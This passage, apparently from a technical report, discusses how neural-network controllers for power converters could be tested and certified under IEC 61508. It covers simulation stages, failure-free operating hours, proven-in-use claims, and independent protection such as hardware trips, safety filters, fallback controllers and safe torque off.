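For a SIL 1 or SIL 2 function that needs only a limit on the network's output, a proof combined with conventional code checks and tests on the real converter should be able to replace the techniques that don't work on network weights. The published work does not yet support this substitution for a SIL 3 function that depends on stability. The proofs cover small systems, and ageing, heat and changing loads will break several of their assumptions.

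The limits that are easiest to prove are also the easiest to enforce without a network. A comparator that opens the switches at 20 A does the same job as the proved requirement, and an assessor can check it in an afternoon. Proofs are more useful for properties that no simple circuit can enforce, such as that oscillations don't grow, but these proofs also depend most on the model.

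## Testing the controller and counting failure-free hours

A stability proof holds for a model of the converter, so the manufacturer also has to test the controller, first in simulation and eventually in real equipment. Tests can expose faults that the model leaves out. They can also support a claimed failure rate, but that takes far more hours of testing than a development project normally allows.

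### From simulation to the field

Engineers test converter controls in stages and replace more of the simulation with real equipment each time.

| Stage | Real parts | Faults in a network that engineers can find |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None | Poor response to rare loads, reward loopholes, trouble with aged components |
| Processor in the loop | Microcontroller and compiled network | Scaling errors, rounding errors, slow calculation |
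| Hardware in the loop | Complete control board | Sensitivity to delay, sensor noise and missed cycles |
| Power bench | Converter and load | Sensitivity to coil saturation, heat and electrical interference |
| Field | The customer's installation | Trouble with loads and supply disturbances that nobody foresaw |

In simulation, engineers can run thousands of load steps overnight and combine faults that would be very hard to create on a real converter, such as a worn capacitor and a drifting current sensor during a short circuit. They also know the true current at every instant, whereas on a bench they have only an instrument's reading. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists this accurate "ground truth" among the advantages of simulation.

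In a processor-in-the-loop test, the compiled network runs on the product's microcontroller while a desktop computer simulates the converter. If the exported program scales the currents wrongly, the duty cycles will differ from the simulated ones at the first load step. The simulation waits for the microcontroller's output, so engineers can measure the calculation time but cannot see how a late output would affect the converter.

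In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real-time simulator generates the sensor voltages for the control board and reads the board's switching signals. If it reads them once per microsecond, it can mismeasure the on-time by about one microsecond in a 100-microsecond cycle, a duty-cycle error of 0.01. In the 48 V converter, this shifts the simulated output by 0.48 V, almost five times the 0.1 V the specification allows, so the simulator has to time the signals much more finely. With a sufficiently accurate simulator, the team can short-circuit the simulated output a thousand times without destroying a transistor.

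In tests on the power bench, the coil actually loses inductance at high current. TR 5469 describes physical tests as useful for effects that are difficult to simulate, such as hardware delays in feedback loops, but says they can cover far fewer conditions than simulation. A bench that makes one load step every ten seconds completes 8,640 a day.

The report recommends running the same scenarios at every simulated level, which also helps locate faults. If a load step overshoots by 0.4 V in simulation and with the processor in the loop, but by 0.7 V with the complete board, the cause is probably delay or signal conversion on the board. Incidents in the field become new scenarios for the simulator.

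At every stage, the team needs a way to recognise a wrong output, such as a current limit or a baseline controller.

### Code coverage

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 recommends more thorough test coverage at higher SILs. It highly recommends that tests enter every routine at SIL 1, execute every statement from SIL 2 up and take every branch from SIL 3 up. At SIL 4 it also highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

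The single run that covers every statement and branch of the small network's inference code can also meet the SIL 4 coverage criterion, because each decision in that code contains only one condition, such as whether a sum is negative. A manufacturer could therefore report the coverage expected at SIL 4 after less than 100 microseconds of testing.

According to TR 5469, the structure of an ordinary program partly matches the structure of the problem, but the structure of most trained models does not.

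### What to measure instead

Researchers have proposed several replacements. Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, and measuring test completeness was one of the five main themes. When they compared the papers with the goals of IEC 61508-3, they found that few addressed how to make tests repeatable and none focused on precisely defining the test configuration. An assessor would want both before accepting any coverage figure.

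Neuron coverage is the share of hidden units that the tests have switched on at least once. It is weak evidence about the control law because high coverage is too easy to achieve. If each test switches on a random half of the 64 units in the small network, ten tests leave an average of only 64 ÷ 2¹⁰ = 0.06 units untested. Covering every combination of units is impractical, because there could be 2⁶⁴ of them, and a rig trying 10,000 a second would need 58 million years. Neuron coverage is still useful for choosing the golden inputs of a hardware self-test.

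Coverage of the operating region relates more directly to the hazards. IEC's 2000 edition of Part 7 says that checking a shutdown function's thresholds to within a fraction δ of each input's range takes about 1/δᵏ evenly spread tests, where *k* is the number of inputs. For 1 per cent accuracy, two inputs need 10,000 tests and six need 10¹². If the tests involve only the network and take one microsecond each, a desktop computer could run all 10¹² in 12 days. If each test also needs the converter to run for ten milliseconds, the same tests take 317 years on a rig.

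A spacing of 10 per cent reduces the grid to a million tests and the rig time to under three hours, but leaves wide gaps. With a current range of 40 A, the tests might include 20 A and 24 A and miss a network that switches on at 22 A. Engineers can close these gaps with a proof over the region or a bound on how steeply the output changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that software testers cannot assume continuity, because a program's output can jump between neighbouring inputs. A network built from ReLU units is easier to test than ordinary software in this respect, because its output never jumps, although it can change very steeply.

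Engineers can also test every pair of conditions. With six inputs divided into ten bands each, this takes at least 100 tests, compared with a million to test every combination. However, pairwise tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as low supply voltage, high load and a hot coil.

Boundary search concentrates tests where the controller is close to failing. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) runs a controller under stresses such as sensor noise and delay, and scores the result for limit violations, worst-case behaviour and recovery time. A statistical model then predicts the score for untested stresses. The next test uses conditions that are likely to occur in service and whose predicted score is highly uncertain and close to the pass mark.

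In simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant, this search needed 152 runs per controller. Two methods that do not follow the boundary needed 280 and 320, and an older boundary search needed 185. Most of the saving therefore comes from searching along the boundary, and less from the new weighting by likelihood. For a converter, the stresses could be load, supply voltage, capacitance, temperature and sensor error. The statistical model can handle these five, since its limit is five to ten dimensions. It assumes that the score varies fairly smoothly, so the search can miss a small isolated region of bad behaviour.

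Of these measures, coverage of the operating region gives an assessor the most to check, and boundary search makes the best use of a limited number of runs, but neither produces a failure rate.

### The zero-failure rule

To support a rate, engineers can run the unchanged controller in representative use and count the hours. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is

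*P*(no failure) = e^(−λ*t*)

Suppose the true rate is λ or higher. The chance of a failure-free run of *t* hours is then at most e^(−λ*t*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, the manufacturer needs this chance to be no more than 0.05:

*t* ≥ −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the hours for the upper limit of each SIL. The last two columns convert them into calendar time:

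| Claim | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | One drive | 1,000 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, under 10⁻⁵ per hour | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2, under 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 years | 125 days |
| SIL 3, under 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

The limit applies to the whole safety function, so hardware failures use up part of it. The earlier hardware example had 25 FIT of undetected failures, which leaves 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the network in a SIL 3 function. The required failure-free time then rises to 40 million hours, or 4.6 years with 1,000 drives running continuously.

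The IEC's table in Annex D of Part 7 (2000 edition) gives a figure ten times as large, 3 × 10⁷ hours for SIL 2 at 95 per cent confidence, because it uses the lower edge of each SIL band. The smaller figure, 3 × 10⁶ hours, is enough to show that the failure rate is below the SIL 2 limit. A manufacturer should still agree the figure with the assessor before starting, because a test of 1,000 drives would take 125 days with the smaller figure and 3.4 years with the larger.

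Littlewood and Strigini also give a Bayesian version of the calculation, which starts from what an observer believes before the test. Someone with no prior knowledge who has seen *t* failure-free hours should expect an even chance of a failure within the next *t* hours. After 125 failure-free days, the manufacturer of the 1,000 drives should therefore expect an even chance of a dangerous failure somewhere in the fleet in the next 125 days. This is compatible with SIL 2, which limits the failure rate of each drive rather than of the whole fleet.

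The same paper cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault adds 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour if every error is dangerous, and 44 of them together exceed the SIL 2 limit. A 125-day trial of 1,000 drives has a 7 per cent chance of triggering any particular fault of this kind.

For aircraft, Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, which would take three billion hours of failure-free testing to demonstrate. Bishop likewise finds, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, that testing cannot show a low enough failure rate for systems like avionics. Converter makers can demonstrate their required rates more easily because those rates are less extreme and they can sell thousands of identical units, whose operating hours can be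 added together.

### When the hours count

Annex D allows a manufacturer to add up hours from several sites if the software version is identical, the pattern of use is similar and there is an effective system for reporting failures. For a neural network, an identical version means the same weights, scaling constants and inference code, so retraining resets the count to zero.

Ladkin and Littlewood want the distribution of inputs to be identical, not just similar. In a talk also called *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because one input took values outside previous experience.

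For a frozen network, operating hours from one application can sometimes support a claim about another. If the chance of failure depends only on the recorded conditions, and no condition is more than *r* times as common in the new application as in the old one, the failure rate can be at most *r* times as high. The manufacturer then needs *r* times as many hours to support the same claim. For example, if the 1,000 drives ran pumps that started once a day and a new customer starts them 20 times a day, a history that supported a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour supports only 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high even for SIL 1. If the new application includes a condition that never occurred in the old one, the history gives no bound.

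Hidden conditions are harder to allow for. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developers had assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A network could similarly depend on the ripple that a 50 Hz supply leaves on the DC link. Operating hours from a European fleet would not expose this dependence before the drive was sold in a country with a 60 Hz supply.

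Manufacturers can collect data with little risk by running the network in shadow mode, where it computes duty cycles but a conventional controller operates the switches. Those hours do not count in full toward the failure-free total, because the conventional controller determines which states the converter enters, and the network's own small errors might have led to different states.

Customers must also notice and report every failure. If they report only half of the dangerous failures, the manufacturer needs twice as many hours without a report. Protection makes underreporting worse, because an operator may reset an overcurrent trip and carry on without reporting it. Ladkin and Littlewood require records of such masked failures too. A drive can store the measurements from just before each trip so that engineers can check whether the network caused it. This check only works if the specification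 defines which outputs are wrong, so engineers can't count the failures of a network whose only reference is a reward.

### Control steps are not separate trials

The PFH limit is per hour, so a failure probability per decision must be converted to an hourly rate before the two can be compared. If each of the controller's 36 million decisions an hour counts as a successful test, the rule of three puts the failure probability after one hour below 3 ÷ 36,000,000, or about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per decision. That looks better than SIL 4, but multiplying it by 36 million decisions an hour gives a bound of three failures per hour. Ladkin criticises Annex D itself for confusing the statistics of separate demands with those of continuous operation.

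The controller's decisions are also not independent, because each duty cycle affects the next measurement and the network receives almost the same inputs millions of times during steady running. An hour at a constant 10 A therefore provides a great deal of evidence about operation at that current but none about the response to load steps.

Counting operating hours avoids most of this problem, because the effects of one load step fade within milliseconds and a long trial includes many separate events. But slower influences remain. If all 1,000 drives are in one factory, the same supply dips affect them all at once. A 125-day trial of solar inverters from May to September misses the high panel voltages of winter.

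Ladkin and Littlewood also require the software to be deterministic and effectively stateless, so that a failure depends on the current input and not on earlier ones. A frozen feedforward network meets this condition. If an ordinary program adds up the voltage error and resets the sum at each start, engineers can treat everything between two resets as one long input. However, they then have far fewer inputs to count, and no two are exactly the same.

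### Simulated hours

A thousand processor cores can simulate three million hours of operation in 30 hours, assuming a 10 kHz control rate (1.08 × 10¹⁴ control steps in total) and one microsecond of computing time per step. However, the resulting failure rate is for the simulated converter, and any error in the simulator is present in all three million hours.

More simulation cannot remove doubt about the simulator itself. If engineers are 90 per cent sure that the simulator reproduces every effect that matters, no number of simulated hours can justify 95 per cent confidence in the real converter. Such doubts are realistic. Strigini (2025) reports in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong.

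TR 5469 recommends assessing the risk from a simulator's simplifications and comparing its results with real measurements. For a converter, engineers can repeat a sample of the simulated load steps on the bench, including some close to the current limit. Agreement between the bench and simulated results supports using the simulator to search for faults. To claim a failure rate from the simulator, engineers would also need evidence for the rare conditions they cannot reproduce on the bench, which usually matter most.

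### Proven in use

Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, manufacturers can use operating history to claim systematic capability for existing software through Route 2S, which relies on evidence that the software is proven in use. Annex D of Part 7 gives the statistical method and allows software developed to SIL 1 to reach SIL 2 after enough successful operation in many applications.

A manufacturer could build an operating history for a learned controller by first selling it as an ordinary control system with independent protection. Once the fleet had recorded three million hours without a dangerous failure, the manufacturer could present those hours in support of a SIL 2 function. The history would have to cover the conditions in which that function acts. For example, if a current limiter never had to act, the drives' running hours would not be evidence that it works.

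Annex D allows this but gives little guidance on when it is valid. Ladkin said in a 2016 talk that the annex had not changed since 1997, and called its advice on operating systems and compilers "woefully misleading". A later mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reports that almost everyone agrees the annex is not enough, but that there is much disagreement about what to add.

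The third edition rewrites Annex D of Part 7, and IEC lists this revision first among the part's significant technical changes. Voting on Part 7 has closed. The contents pages of IEC's 2025 draft list new sections on when operating history is a guide to future use, on difficulties with statistical models and on Route 2S claims. The annex remains informative, so the manufacturer and the assessor will still have to agree on what evidence is sufficient.

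Ladkin and Littlewood say that even with good statistics, assessors usually need to know how the software works internally and which requirements it was designed to meet. For a network, proofs of its limits and a record of its training can provide some of this information. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining several kinds of evidence increases confidence, but not dramatically. Failure-free hours are therefore most persuasive at SIL 1 and SIL 2, as support for limits that the manufacturer has already proved or tested.

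### Certifying a controller from other controllers

Jang and colleagues use conformal risk control, a newer statistical method, to decide whether to release a controller. A second network predicts the controller's risk from the boundary search. The method then adds a safety margin based on how far the network's predictions underestimated the risk of 500 other trained controllers. The final decision is to deploy the controller, reject it, or abstain and let a conventional controller take over.

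The method guarantees that a newly trained controller has at most a 10 per cent chance of being both unsafe and approved. The chance that an approved controller is unsafe can be higher. If the method approved only 20 per cent of controllers, half of those could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. In the simulations, 4.4 per cent of approved controllers were unsafe. This rose to 19.4 per cent when operating conditions differed by 30 per cent from the declared ones, and recalibration reduced it to 9.2 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that the new controller is a typical product of the training process, so it does not apply if a manufacturer trains 20 networks and submits the best one.

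"Safe" here means failing in no more than 5 per cent of scenarios. A scenario lasts 8 hours for the paper machine and 48 hours for the chemical plant, so the permitted failure rates are about 6 × 10⁻³ and 1 × 10⁻³ per hour. These are roughly 600 and 100 times the upper limit for SIL 1, which is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The comparison is rough, because 30 per cent of the scenarios are deliberately stressful and a failure means a low score, not necessarily a dangerous event. Even so, the gap is too wide for the method to support a SIL claim.

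Tightening the threshold brings back the original problem. For 8-hour scenarios, SIL 1 allows a failure probability of 8 × 10⁻⁵ per scenario. Showing directly that the controller meets this limit, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 3 ÷ (8 × 10⁻⁵) = 37,500 failure-free scenarios, or 300,000 hours.

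## Putting independent protection around the network

Few development projects can spare 300,000 failure-free hours. A manufacturer can avoid this requirement by assuming that the network may output anything at any time and adding independent protection that keeps the converter safe regardless. The protection has several layers because faults develop at different speeds. A short circuit can destroy a transistor in microseconds, while an overloaded motor takes minutes to burn out.

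| Layer | What it checks | Reaction time | Can ordinary methods certify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-driver protection | Voltage across a transistor, or current through it | 0.4 to 3 µs | Yes, as a circuit |
| Hardware trips | Current and DC-link voltage against fixed thresholds | About 10 µs | Yes, as a circuit |
| Duty-cycle clamp | Each output of the network | Within the control cycle | Yes, as a few lines of code or logic |
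| Safety filter | Where a command would take the current and voltage | 100 to 200 µs | The code, yes; its model needs separate evidence |
| Fallback controller | Whether a conventional controller could still recover | One or more control cycles | The controller, yes; the switching rule depends on a model |
| Safe torque off | A request from a guard, a button or a monitor | 1 to 70 ms | Yes, up to SIL 3 in existing products |

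### Gate drivers and hardware trips

Each transistor has a gate driver, a small circuit that switches it on and off. Many drivers detect a short circuit by measuring the voltage across the transistor while it conducts. That voltage is normally a few volts and rises steeply in a short circuit. Just after turn-on, the voltage is still falling from the full DC-link voltage, so the driver must ignore the measurement for up to 2 µs, according to the trade magazine Power Systems Design.

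The driver must turn off a short-circuited transistor within microseconds. *Review on Short-Circuit Protection Methods for SiC MOSFETs* (Lyu, Ali and colleagues, 2024) collects tests in which a silicon transistor survived a short circuit for about 33 µs. Silicon carbide transistors, which switch faster and waste less energy, survived for 5 to 22 µs, and less when hot or at a higher voltage. Texas Instruments' *Overall Summary of SiC vs IGBT Power Module SC Observation* recommends starting the turn-off within 1 µs for silicon carbide and 2 µs for silicon. A circuit that measures the current through a resistor can react this quickly. In Texas Instruments' *Shunt Based Measurements* (2025), the gate began to turn off 380 nanoseconds after the current started to rise.

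Turning off too abruptly can also destroy the transistor, because the inductance of the wiring produces a voltage spike when the current collapses. With a 400 V supply, Texas Instruments measured 1,230 V across a transistor rated for 1,200 V. A larger gate resistor slowed the turn-off and reduced the peak to 860 V, but increased the losses in normal operation. As the transistor's gate insulation degrades with age, healthy operation can start to look like a short circuit, so *AC Power Cycling Test Setup and Condition Monitoring Tools* (2023) suggests adjusting the detection threshold to match. These problems are the same whichever controller computes the duty cycles, and engineers can analyse the circuit with an ordinary FMEDA.

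Gate drivers react only to very large currents. For smaller ones, a comparator checks the measured current against a fixed threshold and turns off all the switches. Suppose a wrong command puts 400 V across a coil of 2 millihenries. The current rises by 400 ÷ 0.002 = 200,000 A per second, or 0.2 A per microsecond. If the comparator trips at 45 A and the whole chain from sensor to transistor takes 10 µs, the current peaks at

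45 + 10 × 0.2 = 47 A

which is well inside a transistor limit of 60 A.

A check in the 10 kHz control loop is much slower than the comparator. If the current passes 45 A just after a measurement, the processor reads it almost 100 µs later and needs another cycle to compute and apply its response. By then the current can reach 45 A + 200 A/ms × 0.2 ms = 85 A. To keep the current within 60 A, the software's trip threshold would have to be 20 A, which may be less than the normal load current. Even the comparator is too slow if a short circuit leaves only one microhenry of wiring inductance in the path. The current then rises by 400 A per microsecond, and only the gate driver can act in time.

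After the switches open, the energy stored in the coil keeps current flowing through the diodes beside the transistors. This current charges the DC link, which can damage both the transistors and the capacitors, according to *AC Power Cycling Test Setup and Condition Monitoring Tools*. At 47 A the coil holds 2.2 J. A small 20-microfarad link at 400 V holds 1.6 J, so if it absorbs all the coil's energy, its voltage rises to about 617 V. At the software check's 85 A, it would rise to about 940 V. A designer can connect a varistor, which conducts only at high voltage, across the link to absorb such surges.

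### Clamps and safety filters

A clamp restricts each duty cycle to a fixed range. It is easy to certify but gives little protection, because a duty cycle that is harmless for one cycle can be dangerous when repeated. In the 48 V converter, a clamp at 0.8 still lets the coil current rise by 2.6 A per cycle while the output is at 12 V. Starting from a 10 A load, the current passes 30 A in eight cycles.

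A clamp that prevented this by itself would have to be very tight. With a coil resistance of 0.05 Ω, a current of 30 A drops 1.5 V across the coil, so the duty cycle could never exceed 13.5 ÷ 48 = 0.28. The converter needs a duty cycle of 0.26 just to supply its 10 A load, which leaves the network almost no room to adjust it. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that simple output limits can make an AI component mimic the limiter and lose the benefit of using AI. It suggests barrier functions instead for systems whose state responds with a delay.

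A control barrier function *h* measures the remaining margin. It is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. A safety filter lets a command through only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

so the margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies the condition. For a 45 A limit, *h* is 45 − *i*. With α = 2,000 per second and a current of 40 A, the current may rise by at most 10,000 A per second, or 1 A per cycle, which corresponds to 20 V across the 2-millihenry coil. At 44 A the filter allows 4 V, and at 45 A it allows none.

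α determines how much model error the filter can tolerate. With α = 10,000 per second, the filter at 40 A allows the current to reach exactly 45 A in one cycle. If the coil has lost half its inductance at high current, the current reaches 50 A. With α = 2,000 per second and the same loss of inductance, it reaches only 42 A.

A filter of this kind would give Yang and colleagues' inverter controller the hard current limit it lacks. Researchers have designed several for grid-forming converters, which set a grid's voltage and frequency rather than following them. *Safety Filter for Limiting the Current of Grid-Forming Matrix Modular Multilevel Converters* (Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler, 2025) derives a formula for the corrected command, so the filter needs no iterative solver and engineers can bound its running time. *Constrained Grid-Forming Control for Photovoltaic Systems* (Afshari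 and Groß, 2026) enforces limits on the alternating current, the DC-link voltage and the converter's output voltage together.

Both groups tested their filters only in simulation. Schneeberger and colleagues prove in advance that the current stays within its limit, but they model the grid voltage as constant on the filter's timescale. Afshari and Groß cover only faults that affect all three phases equally, although they acknowledge that unequal faults are common.

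A filter should also leave a well-behaved controller alone. Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024), in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, prove that theirs does so within a normal operating region, which makes it more acceptable to companies that have spent years tuning a controller. This proof uses a formula for the existing controller. For a neural network, engineers would probably have to approximate the control law with a polynomial, and the researchers leave the effect of approximation errors to future work. The guarantee that current and voltage stay within limits does not depend on what the network does.

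*Safety-Enhanced Self-Learning for Optimal Power Converter Control* (Wan, Xu and Dragičević, 2023) provides some hardware evidence. It put a safety policy around a controller that was still learning on a real two-level converter, when dangerous commands are most likely. A manufacturer seeking certification would freeze the network first. Even with a frozen network, a safety filter like this one runs inside the control loop and has the same 200 µs delay as any other software check, so the comparator is still needed.

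### Handing over to a conventional controller

The protection can switch control of the converter from the network to a conventional controller instead of correcting individual commands. This is called the Simplex architecture. The switch must happen before the converter reaches a limit, while the conventional controller can still recover.

The handover to the conventional controller must begin before the DC link reaches its voltage limit, as the braking motor from the earlier example shows. The motor returns 5 kW to a one-millifarad link, which stores 320 J at its 800 V limit. Suppose the conventional controller needs 200 µs to take over and then reduces the braking power steadily to zero over 10 ms. During that time the link receives another 1 + 25 = 26 J. The handover must therefore begin before the link reaches 294 J, or about 767 V. If it begins at 780 V, the converter is still within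 its limit, but the voltage then peaks at 813 V.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the switching condition automatically. It uses a barrier function to prove which states the conventional controller can recover from. At every step, a decision module predicts the function's value one step ahead under the network's proposed command, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and switches to the conventional controller if the result is zero or less. The module also switches if the state is so close to the edge of its permitted range that it could leave within one step.

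The researchers tested the method on a real-time simulator, with a neural network controlling the voltage of a 480 V solar inverter. The network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 ms on average, compared with 102.3 ms for the conventional controller. It never triggered the switch in its performance tests, so they also tested a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. The module switched at an average of 492.1 V, about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded the 494.4 V limit. In that configuration, the voltage in their mathematical model differed from the simulator's by at most 0.08 per cent, which the 0.46 per cent margin covered.

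However, each step lasted 3.2 ms, long enough for the current in the 2-millihenry coil to rise by 640 A. A fallback with such long steps is useful against slow voltage drift, but hardware has to handle overcurrent.

The conventional controller must also be ready to take over. If it is a PI controller that keeps adding up the voltage error while the network is controlling the converter, a small uncorrected error can push the sum far out of range. With an integral gain of 0.5 per volt-second, an error of 0.1 V lasting ten seconds shifts the PI controller's duty cycle by 0.5. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the sum so that the standby controller's output matches the duty cycle in use.

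Switching back too early can start a cycle, repeated many times a second, in which the network pushes the converter towards the limit and loses control again. Schneeberger and colleagues describe how conventional current limiters that switch on at a threshold also often activate repeatedly, disturbing the converter each time. Damare and colleagues hand control back only if the margin would last several steps at its present rate of change. A steady voltage passes that test however small the margin, so they also require the voltage and other measured quantities to be several steps away from the edges of their ranges.

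They call this rule heuristic and say it does not affect safety. It does not affect the voltage limit they prove, but repeated switching can excite a resonance. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a safety filter intervenes only a finite number of times. The proof does not give that number, so a manufacturer would still want a simple counter that keeps the conventional controller in use after, say, three handovers in an hour.

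An MPC fallback may be too complex to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation and demonstrates the method on simulated robots and aircraft. In a converter, the checks would have to finish within the control cycle, and they would become the part that needs certifying.

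### Safe torque off

STO is the slowest layer but the easiest to buy with a certificate. ABB lists it at SIL 3 for its ACS880 industrial drives.

SEW-Eurodrive's *Response times of STO function* lists a delay of less than 1 ms from loss of the input signal to loss of torque. ABB's *Safe torque off function (+Q967)* lists a typical delay of 2 ms and a maximum of 20 ms for an older range, or 70 ms with a typical safety relay. A motor running at 3,000 revolutions per minute turns three and a half times in 70 ms and then coasts, because STO removes torque but does not brake. If coasting is dangerous, the designer can use safe stop 1, which slows the motor before triggering STO. A timer should trigger STO even if the network never slows the motor.

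STO cannot prevent failed transistors from jerking a permanent-magnet motor. According to ABB, the jerk turns the shaft by at most 180 degrees divided by the number of pole pairs, or 45 degrees for a motor with four pairs. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safe Torque Off function* warns that, with some settings, its inverter may restart automatically when the STO inputs receive a valid signal again. If the network is still commanding full speed, the motor would then start at once, so the designer should require a separate start command.

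### Shared parts and shared failures

These layers protect against the network only if the same fault cannot disable both. A shared reference voltage can cause errors in both the controller and the trip, as the shared current sensor did earlier. Suppose both use a 3.3 V supply as their reference, and the regulator fails and delivers 4.3 V. The processor reads every current 23 per cent too low and drives the real current up, while the comparator's threshold rises from 45 A to 58.6 A. The current gains another 2 A before the switches open and peaks at 60.6 A, just over the transistor's limit. A separate reference for the comparator prevents this.

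A clamp or filter that runs on the network's own processor is more exposed to shared faults. A stopped clock halts both programs, and a programming error in the network's code can overwrite the filter's limits in memory. Hardware memory protection can stop one program from writing to the other's data, and fixed time slots can stop it from using up the other's processor time. Neither helps if the processor fails, so an independent watchdog has to open the switches when the program stops signaling it.

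Engineers describe shared hardware failures with a β-factor, the fraction of failures that disable two channels at once. If the trip has 100 FIT of undetected dangerous failures and β is 2 per cent, two of those FIT also affect the controller. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-2 has rules for redundant channels on one chip, which are also a good guide for a network and its monitor. Each channel needs its own physical block on the chip, with its own inputs and outputs. The estimated β must not exceed 25 per cent, and the function cannot go above SIL 3. At 25 per cent, the same trip has 25 FIT of shared failures, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is half the rate allowed for the pump drive in the earlier example. A comparator on a separate chip costs little and avoids most of this analysis.

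According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, the monitor may use AI, but the manufacturer then has to consider how independent it is of the main network. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, hardware and sensors for the two. For most converter limits, a comparator differs more from the main network than any second network would.

### Equipment with no simple safe state

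Most of these layers end by turning the switches off, which is the wrong response for some equipment.

The safe way to shut down a permanent-magnet motor drive depends on the motor's speed. At high speed, the motor keeps charging the DC link after the switches open. A motor that produces 0.1 V per revolution per minute reaches 1,200 V at 12,000 revolutions per minute. A converter with an 800 V limit can run it at that speed only by using part of the current to weaken the magnetic field, and opening the switches stops that current. The usual remedy is to turn on all three lower switches, which short-circuits the motor and keeps its current away from the link. At low speed, however, this can brake the motor hard, so opening the switches is safer. In this example, the changeover comes below 8,000 revolutions per minute, the speed at which the motor produces 800 V. Conventional logic can choose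 between the two actions without the network, but it needs a trustworthy speed signal.

A converter is harder to protect when the grid depends on it. Suppose two 100 kW converters share a load of 140 kW on an island. If one trips, the other has to supply 140 per cent of its rating and soon trips as well, leaving everyone without power. Limiting the current without tripping is better but can also fail. According to Afshari and Groß, limiting at the transistors stops an overcurrent within a few switching cycles, but it effectively disables the higher-level controls and often causes instability. Another common limiter keeps the current within its range but can make the converter lose synchronism with the grid. They find that no single tuning works well for every fault and overload.

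Solar panels deliver less power as their voltage drops below the maximum-power point, so an overloaded DC link can collapse. The protection must therefore prevent the link voltage from falling too low as well as rising too high, while the converter keeps supplying the grid.

In a supply for a hospital ventilator, losing the output is the hazard. The designer has to provide another source, such as a battery with its own conventional converter, and enough stored energy to bridge the handover. For a 100 W load that runs at 48 V and tolerates a drop to 36 V, one millifarad of capacitance can power the load for five milliseconds. The second converter must detect the failure and take over within that time. The network can still run the main supply, but tripping that supply is safe only if the backup works every time.

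### Harm below every trip level

Some damage, such as slow overheating, can develop while every measurement stays within its limit. In a converter rated for 30 A with a trip at 45 A, a network could hold the current at 40 A indefinitely, heating the windings at (40 ÷ 30)² = 1.8 times the rated level. As Afshari and Groß note, transistors tolerate brief overcurrents but not sustained ones. Conventional protection can allow for this by subtracting the square of the rated current from the square of the actual current, adding up the difference over time, and tripping when the total reaches a set value. If that value is 7,000 A²s, the converter can run at 40 A for 10 seconds but at 44 A for less than 7.

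Oscillation is harder to detect. A DC link that swings by 20 V around 600 V never approaches an 800 V trip. If the torque swings with it at 15 Hz, the shaft goes through 1.3 million load cycles a day. Engineers can add a monitor for oscillation, but they have to know which frequencies and amplitudes are harmful, and these depend partly on what else is connected.

A faster controller can cause an oscillation without making any individual mistake. A converter that holds its output perfectly steady draws constant power, so when its input voltage falls, it draws more current. At 400 V and 5 kW, it behaves for small changes like a negative resistance of 400² ÷ 5,000 = 32 Ω. Suppose it receives its power through a filter with an inductance of 1 millihenry and a capacitance of 100 microfarads. The filter remains stable only if its series resistance *R* satisfies

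*R* > *L* ÷ (*C* × 32) = 0.31 Ω

One converter runs steadily with 0.5 Ω of resistance. Adding a second identical converter to the same filter raises the required resistance to 0.63 Ω, so the voltage starts to oscillate at about 500 Hz. A slow PI controller might not have caused this, because it cannot hold its output steady against changes at 500 Hz. Replacing it with a fast neural network can therefore destabilise an installation that worked for years. A stability proof for one converter does not cover the addition of a second unless the proof's model includes both.

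Resonance between controls and a grid has caused a large power cut. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in England, and the disturbance set off an oscillation in the voltage controls of the Hornsea One offshore wind farm. The turbines' own protection shut them down, and the wind farm lost 737 MW almost at once. Other generators failed too, the grid frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and about a million customers lost power. The wind farm used conventional controls, not a neural network, but the event shows that protection can turn an oscillation into a blackout even when it works correctly.

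### Identical converters tripping together

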